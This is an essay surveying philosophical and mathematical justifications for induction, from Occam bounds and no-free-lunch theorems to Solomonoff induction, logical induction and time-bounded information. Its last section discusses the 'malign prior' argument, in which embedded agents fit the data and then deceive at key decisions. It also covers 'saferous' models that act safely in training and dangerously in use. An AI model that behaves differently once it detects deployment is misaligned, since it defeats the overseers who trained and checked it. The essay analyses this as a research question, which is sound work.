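Reusing a test set often does less damage than the worst case allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections that researchers had been reusing for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models that had scored best on the old tests generally still did best on the new ones. Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to the new images being slightly harder to classify.

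### Herrmann's objection

The proof of the Occam bound requires only that the models' weights add up to at most 1 and that we fix them before seeing the data. It doesn't assume that models with short codewords are simple, so it would still work if we gave the shortest codeword to a complicated program of a billion bits.

Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, uses this point to argue that the theorem of Blumer and colleagues does not support a preference for simplicity. Herrmann proves a similar theorem for an "Anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers an equally small number of the most complex hypotheses. If the first theorem justified preferring simple hypotheses, the second would justify preferring complex ones. Herrmann concludes that learning succeeds because the learner considers only a small enough set of hypotheses that is certain to contain an approximately correct one.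 In Herrmann's view, this certainty depends on an unstated assumption that the hypotheses in the class are similar to one another.

Judea Pearl wrote in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Shalizi (2010) illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all possible classification rules and considers only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m up to the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such rules, and the last one's number has more than 10^2,990 digits. If one of these rules fits all the data, its error is at most about 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

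These rules are long in the original numbering, but anyone who has the list can name one of them in 8 bits. Any small class fixed in advance gives its members short codes in the same way. The Occam bound therefore still holds despite the objection, but we can't use it to choose the code.

Ebtekar and colleagues show why that choice matters. Modulo 19, there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The two classes protect equally well against overfitting. But if the true function is f(x) = x, no function in the second class matches it on more than three of the 19 inputs.

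Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Anti-Occam algorithms are not well defined in general, because a function can have infinitely many descriptions, in which case none is the most complex. Shalizi doubts this criticism because the algorithms seem well defined once we fix a way of describing hypotheses, and Occam algorithms also depend on that choice.

The second part of the reply is stronger. An Occam algorithm allows descriptions at least as long as the target's, so its search always includes the target, without any assumption about similarity. A learner that considers some other small set needs prior knowledge to be sure the set contains a good hypothesis. Ordering hypotheses by length is also practical, because we can start the length limit at zero and raise it until something fits.

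However, the number of examples still depends on the length of the target's description. Most yes-or-no functions of 20 bits take about a million bits to describe. Guaranteeing an error of 1 per cent on such a function would take about 73 million examples, although there are only about a million possible inputs. The reply therefore assumes that the target's description is short enough for the available data, instead of assuming that the class contains a good hypothesis. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms don't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they defend the preference for simple hypotheses on practical grounds.

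*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) defends a different preference, for simple classes of hypotheses. It measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, which doesn't depend on how we write the hypotheses down. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. A 1989 theorem of Blumer and colleagues implies that about 83,000 examples are enough to learn a class of VC dimension 10 to within 1 per cent error, with 99 per cent confidence. VC dimension can be very different from the number of adjustable parameters. The sine curves sin(ax) have only one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite because there is no limit to how many inputs they can label in every combination.

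Sterkenburg's guarantee is relative to the class, because it ensures only a hypothesis close to the best one in that class. A sequel covers learners that use many classes and trade fit against simplicity. Sterkenburg explains that for these learners, we also have to choose the classes and their weights before seeing the data.

### Changed sources and missing short models

All these bounds require future data to come from the same source as the examples. The regret bound for Solomonoff induction holds for any sequence, so it doesn't have this requirement. Suppose the 1,000-bit model with an error of at most 0.7 per cent goes into use, and 10 per cent of its inputs come from a new source. Without labelled examples from that source, the theory doesn't limit the error on those inputs. The model could be wrong on all of them, so the bound on its overall error rises to about 10.6 per cent. Zhu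 and colleagues show that labelled examples from the new source restore the guarantee. If those examples played no part in choosing the model, the bound again has no term for description length.

The bounds also don't guarantee that a short model that fits will exist. Most sets of labels, like most strings, have no short description. If coin tosses decided the "yes" or "no" labels of 100,000 examples, the chance that any model of 1,000 bits or fewer would fit them all would be at most 2^(−99,000). No-free-lunch theorems show more generally that, averaged over all possible targets, no learner beats guessing on inputs it hasn't seen. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore think the key question for AI is more about the world than the learner: "why is the data that we care about so simple?"

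## What could justify a preference among models

Whether a short model fits the data depends on the code used to measure its length, and in learning theory the user chooses that code. Past success can't justify the choice, because relying on past success is already a form of induction. Some philosophers and computer scientists therefore try to show only that no method within our reach could do much better than a given one, not that the given method will predict well. Their arguments are strongest for learners with unlimited time.

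### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems rule out any justification that uses the data alone. The simplest version has a short proof. Take the functions that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and suppose we have seen the outputs for m of those inputs.

1. Each of the other n − m inputs can have any of the k outputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data.
2. If we fix the output at one unseen input, the other n − m − 1 remain free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions have that output.
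3. This number is the same whichever output we fix, so counting the fitting functions gives no reason to expect one output rather than another.

In the example modulo 19, the count therefore gives no reason to prefer f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0, over the cubic, which sends 0 to 9.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same count to show that the success of simple formulas on earlier problems does not justify preferring them on the next one. We can number the 19¹⁹ functions modulo 19. A series of problems is then itself a function, from each problem's position to the number of its solution, so the theorem applies to it. Even if every problem so far has had a solution of the form ax + b, the next solution has that form in only one in 19¹⁷ (about 5 × 10²¹) of the possible continuations.

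The argument also applies to evolution, because selection can strengthen a bias in the initial population but can't create one. For example, each creature in an infinite population might be born with a fixed function modulo 19. Each day the creatures all receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of the creatures that survive the inputs 4, 8 and 11 would survive a new input on the fourth day. If instead one creature in 1,000 had started with f(x) = x and the rest had random functions, about 88 per cent would survive it.

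The theorem treats all functions as equally likely. That is also an assumption, and under it past data give no information about new cases. To learn anything, we have to start with a different assumption, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

### The choice of programming language

Solomonoff induction starts from program length, which depends on the universal computer. In the eight-bit example, a 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1, and an 18-bit program stores 01010101 and then prints zeros. We can build a second universal computer on which the program that ends in zeros is the shorter one. This computer prints 01010101 followed by zeros if its input starts with 0, and otherwise passes the bits after the first to the original computer.

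On the second computer, the stored list takes 1 bit and the alternating program takes 11. If we consider only these two programs, the odds that the tenth symbol is a 1 were 256 to 1 on the first computer, but on the second they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of a 0. Every theorem about Solomonoff induction holds for both computers. If a 1 arrives, the second computer's prediction incurs a loss of about 10 bits, and from then on the two computers give identical predictions.

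Ten bits decide the prediction after nine symbols, though they hardly matter over a million. We could also build in a much longer list. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that if we fix a sequence length in advance, some universal prior distributes its probability over sequences of that length however we like. Sterkenburg points out that the order of choices matters. If we fix two computers first, the difference between their complexity values, divided by the amount of data, tends to zero as we collect more data. But if we fix the data first, we can choose computers that make the difference as large as we like.

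### Does Solomonoff induction support Occam's razor?

Solomonoff induction favours short programs, and its predictions converge on every computable source, so it appears to support Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg objects that the convergence doesn't depend on the preference for short programs. It requires only that the mixture give every computable source some positive weight. A mixture with any computable positive weights belongs to the same family of universal predictors. We can also generate this family by feeding the computer biased coin tosses instead of fair ones, in which case program length no longer determines the weights.

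Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to using Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning. For any computable predictor, however bad, some universal computer runs only that predictor up to a given limit on program length or running time, so the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction on that computer. The approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, because no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence. In 2023, the philosopher Sven Neth turned this into a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction, whose answers to two worries conflict. They answer the worry about the choice of computer by saying that all versions converge in the end, and the worry about incomputability by proposing approximations, but two approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

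This criticism also affects how we interpret the experiments on random neural networks, in which functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity were far more common. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but sees it as evidence of one particular inductive bias. Calling that bias an approximation to the universal prior doesn't explain why it suits real data, and we still need to find out which data it suits.

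I think the objection about Occam's razor succeeds, but it leaves the regret bound intact.

 That bound concerns rival predictors rather than the world, which suggests a different kind of justification.

### Competing with accessible methods

Convergence on computable sources is reassuring only if our data come from a computable source, and we can't check that in advance. Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher of science, responded to this kind of problem by suggesting that, although we can't prove induction will succeed, we might prove that it succeeds whenever any method does. His own version, which extrapolated observed frequencies, convinced few people.

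The philosopher Gerhard Schurz revived the idea by comparing induction only with accessible methods, meaning those we could actually use. His meta-induction records how well each accessible method has predicted so far and gives more weight to those that have done better. The bound for mixtures shows why this works for log loss. If we average 1,000 methods with equal starting weights, our total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, on any sequence. This holds even if the data are coin tosses and no accessible method has an advantage. Schurz then adds the empirical premise that methods that extend past patterns have so far predicted better than the alternatives, so meta-induction favours them.

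The bound doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so the argument isn't circular. It is also compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, because it guarantees only that we will do nearly as well as the best method on our list, and we will fail if all of those methods fail.

### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues extend this idea from a list of methods to all programs. They measure how accessible something is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. The full text of *Hamlet* is one instruction for retrieving the play, and a compressed file is a shorter one. For a computer with internet access, a one-line download command is enough. A library of every possible book would not help, because directions to the right book would be about as long as the book.

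The information vantage point is all the data and code that the learner can already reach. We write it as a string q that the universal computer can read at any time, and M^q(x) is the chance that a random program with access to q prints x. Under the ordinary bound, Solomonoff induction may lose by a billion bits to a predictor with a billion-bit program. If the learner can download that predictor, a short command is enough to retrieve it, and the possible loss shrinks to roughly the length of the command.

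Their main theorem gives a tighter limit. Let p be the code of a rival predictor. The information that p adds about the data x is

I(p : x) = log( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ),

where M^(p,q) can read both p and q. The theorem states that the regret of M^q against the rival is at most I(p : x) plus a constant that depends only on the universal computer. The proof has three steps:

1. A universal computer that can read p can run it as a program. So M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x.
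2. The regret of M^q is therefore at most log( M^p(x) / M^q(x) ) plus a constant.
3. A computer that can read both p and q can ignore q, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of M^p(x). Replacing M^p with M^(p,q) gives the theorem.

A rival with a million random bits in its code has a very long program, but it gains nothing unless those bits are related to the data. A rival that stores the results of 100 future coin tosses can win by about 100 bits, but nobody could write it on purpose. Another theorem shows that if a program of r bits generates a rival's code, using any number of random bits, the code contains on average at most about r bits of extra information about x, because M^q already gives the generating program a weight of about 2^(−r). If human thought is computable, this limit also applies to people who design predictors.

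This is a better answer to no free lunch than an appeal to simplicity, because it explains why we can ignore most rivals. We still have to choose a computer, though. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest agreeing on a basic machine that makes the constants small, and storing other languages in q. But the second computer in the eight-bit example also satisfies the theorem, so the choice of computer can still determine predictions made from a few symbols.

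Solomonoff induction's predictions also depend on whether we treat old data as part of q or as the start of the sequence. After a million zeros in one sequence, it assigns almost all its probability to another 0. If the zeros are in q and a new sequence begins, it keeps a fixed minimum probability for a 1, because its guarantee compares it with other predictors on the new sequence alone. Starting a new sequence for each episode gives a separate guarantee for each one, but over 100 episodes the total allowance for extra loss is 100 times as large.

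The theorem covers only log loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M^q guesses wrong every time, while "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

### What changes when time is limited

Approximating M^q by running programs in parallel takes time exponential in the length of the predictor we want to match. A good vantage point can reduce this length. If a 1,000-bit predictor is already in a library and a 20-bit instruction retrieves it, the exponential factor in the running time falls from 2^1,000 to 2^20, or about a million. As with the libraries used in program search, this helps only if the library contains something close to the right predictor.

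The theorem's notion of information is also wrong for a learner with limited time. By the theorem's measure, the stored answers to 1,000 hard puzzles contain almost no information, because a short but slow program could work them out. But a rival with the list could beat every fast learner by nearly 1,000 bits. For fast learners, computation can also create information, since anyone who spent centuries working out the answers would have created some. Ebtekar and colleagues leave time-limited accessibility to future work.

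### Logical induction

A learner with limited time is uncertain about facts that its data and code already determine. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty. It assigns "the ten-billionth digit of π is 7" a probability of 0 or 1, even if nobody has calculated the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a standard for judging the probabilities a learner gives such statements before the answers are known.

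"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner sets a price for every share each day while a slower process proves theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares at 30 cents in statements that a particular digit of π is 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader could sell these shares and gain 20 cents on each, on average. To prevent this, the reasoner has to settle on a price near 10 cents, unless some fast trader can find a pattern in the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the same criterion. For example, logical inductors learn to predict theorems before they are proved and come to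 trust their own reasoning.

*Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper on the same theory, proves that a computable logical inductor exists. Its algorithm goes through the possible traders, adding more each day, and combines them into one "supertrader". It then looks for prices at which the supertrader has no profitable trades. Such prices exist because each strategy must change gradually as prices change.

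The same requirement limits the damage from Putnam's argument. We can still construct a sequence by choosing, each day, the bit the reasoner considers less likely. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit, but the rules forbid this. The price can settle so close to 50 cents that any permitted trade is tiny. The reasoner never learns the sequence, but no permitted trader can exploit this failure without limit.

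Logical induction replaces the standard "no accessible predictor does much better" with "no fast trader makes unlimited profits", which a computable method can meet. But the method still enumerates traders and searches for prices by brute force. Its guarantees are mostly about the long run, so we can't use them to decide which model to trust after a thousand examples.

### Structure that a fast learner can find

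*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and five colleagues, changes the measure of information instead. It uses MDL's two-part code but allows only programs that run within a time limit. For a random source X, we choose the program P that minimises

(length of P) + (average of log(1/P(x)) over data x from X).

The length of the best program is the source's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with this much time can extract. The second term is the source's time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that learner.

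For example, a 5,000-bit program may be enough to produce a pseudorandom generator's million-bit output. For a fast learner, however, that output has time-bounded entropy close to a million bits and epiplexity close to zero, because a tiny program that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 at every step predicts it as well as any other fast program.

On this measure, deterministic computation can create information, and the order of the data matters. A learner that reads two large primes and then their product can calculate the product. If factoring is hard, a learner that reads the product first can't quickly find the primes, so it needs extra bits for them. In Shannon's theory, the total information is the same in both orders.

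The definition assumes someone has found the best program within the time limit. Each candidate runs quickly, but finding the best one may be slow. In practice, the researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks, so the estimate depends on what gradient descent finds. They report that epiplexity tracks later performance and helps identify changes to the training data that improve generalisation. They present it as a guide to choosing data and contrast it with principles for choosing models, so it doesn't justify a preference among models, which no free lunch leaves unjustified.

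### Learning as saved search time

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) argue that time is the quantity to optimise. They consider tasks with a checker, such as proving a theorem or writing code that passes its tests. Brute force eventually solves any such task that has a solution, so past data aren't needed for accuracy, but they can make the search faster.

Since Levin search takes twice as long for each extra bit of program, describing a solution method in Δ fewer bits with the help of past data makes the search 2^Δ times as fast. Achille and Soatto prove that the greatest possible speed-up from a data set D, for a solution h, satisfies

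log(speed-up) = K(h) − K(h | D),

up to small terms. The right-hand side is the number of bits that D saves in describing h. This closely resembles the vantage-point theorem, except that shared information now saves time instead of log loss.

Achille and Soatto also show that the log of the speed-up from past data can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the data and tasks. If that process has a 30-bit description, past data can speed up the search by at most a factor of about a billion. A search for a 1,000-bit solution that would take 2^1,000 steps would still take about 2^970. They conclude that learning saves the most time when the process is complex. This is consistent with the guarantees for simple sources, because a simple source takes few examples to learn but has little that a learner can reuse.

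The result assumes a checker, which prediction lacks because nobody can check a continuation before it arrives. Also, when Achille and Soatto convert a random search into a deterministic one, they count the steps searched but not the computation needed to obtain the model's probabilities. Suppose the task is to find two large primes and D contains their product. D determines the primes, so K(h | D) is tiny and the theorem allows an enormous speed-up. But a model that gave the primes a high probability would first have to factor the product. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the possible speed-up from learning, and a practical learner may get much less.

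### Programs that contain agents

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection to the universal prior. Some of the short programs that fit our data might contain intelligent agents who want to influence our predictions. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020):

1. The universal prior penalises length but not running time. A short program can therefore simulate an entire universe for long enough for intelligent life to evolve.
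2. The inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior, and that a simple way of reading bits from their universe counts as one of its programs.
3. They could arrange for those bits to match our data, which would preserve the program's weight, and then change a prediction just before an important decision.

Xu guesses that such a universe might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify, using Conway's Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, as a guide. Xu estimates that the data identifying an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The rival model also needs bytes to specify our universe and where in it our data come from. The agents can concentrate on important decisions made with versions of the prior that favour their own universe. Xu roughly estimates that this favours them by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to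 40 bits.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then deceives us must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly. Xu replies that the switch to deception needs no extra code, because the agents decide on it themselves.

The blogger nostalgebraist makes a stronger objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The agents live inside a computer program, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is extremely slow. A commenter replied that agents don't need to run the whole search to influence it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it will choose between them without simulating it. Whether the argument works then depends on how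 much easier it is to influence a search than to run it, which nobody has established.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth, initially a sceptic, accepts part of the argument. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. A program that models the world directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a decision-maker's sensors rather than, say, from inside a star. A program containing agents who simulate only decision-makers can omit much of this specification. But the agents' universe must also be simple, produce life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

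The regret bound limits the number of errors that the agents can cause, but one could be enough if it affected the right decision.

A practical search is very unlikely to find a simulated universe. Suppose a simulated universe takes 10⁵⁰ steps to produce its first useful prediction. A speed prior that divides a program's weight by its running time penalises the universe by only 166 bits, so it could still have some influence on the ideal sum. But a search with a budget of 10²⁵ steps can't run it that far, and neither can a neural network with a fixed number of layers.

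A reviewer of Xu's essay argues that the problem could still affect speed priors and neural networks, because a capable model could reason about possible simulators without simulating them. Evan Hubinger also argues that a fast program may contain its own search, which could pursue a different goal. Both possibilities require the practical search to find a model with sophisticated reasoning, and neither the reviewer nor Hubinger shows how likely that is.

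One part of the objection clearly carries over, and it doesn't require other universes. Ebtekar and colleagues call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, safe and saferous models fit the training data equally well. A preference for short programs favours the safe model if the condition takes extra code to describe. If it takes 20 bits, the safe model starts with an advantage of about a million to one. But a model that can already distinguish training from use may need very little extra code, and then the advantage mostly disappears.
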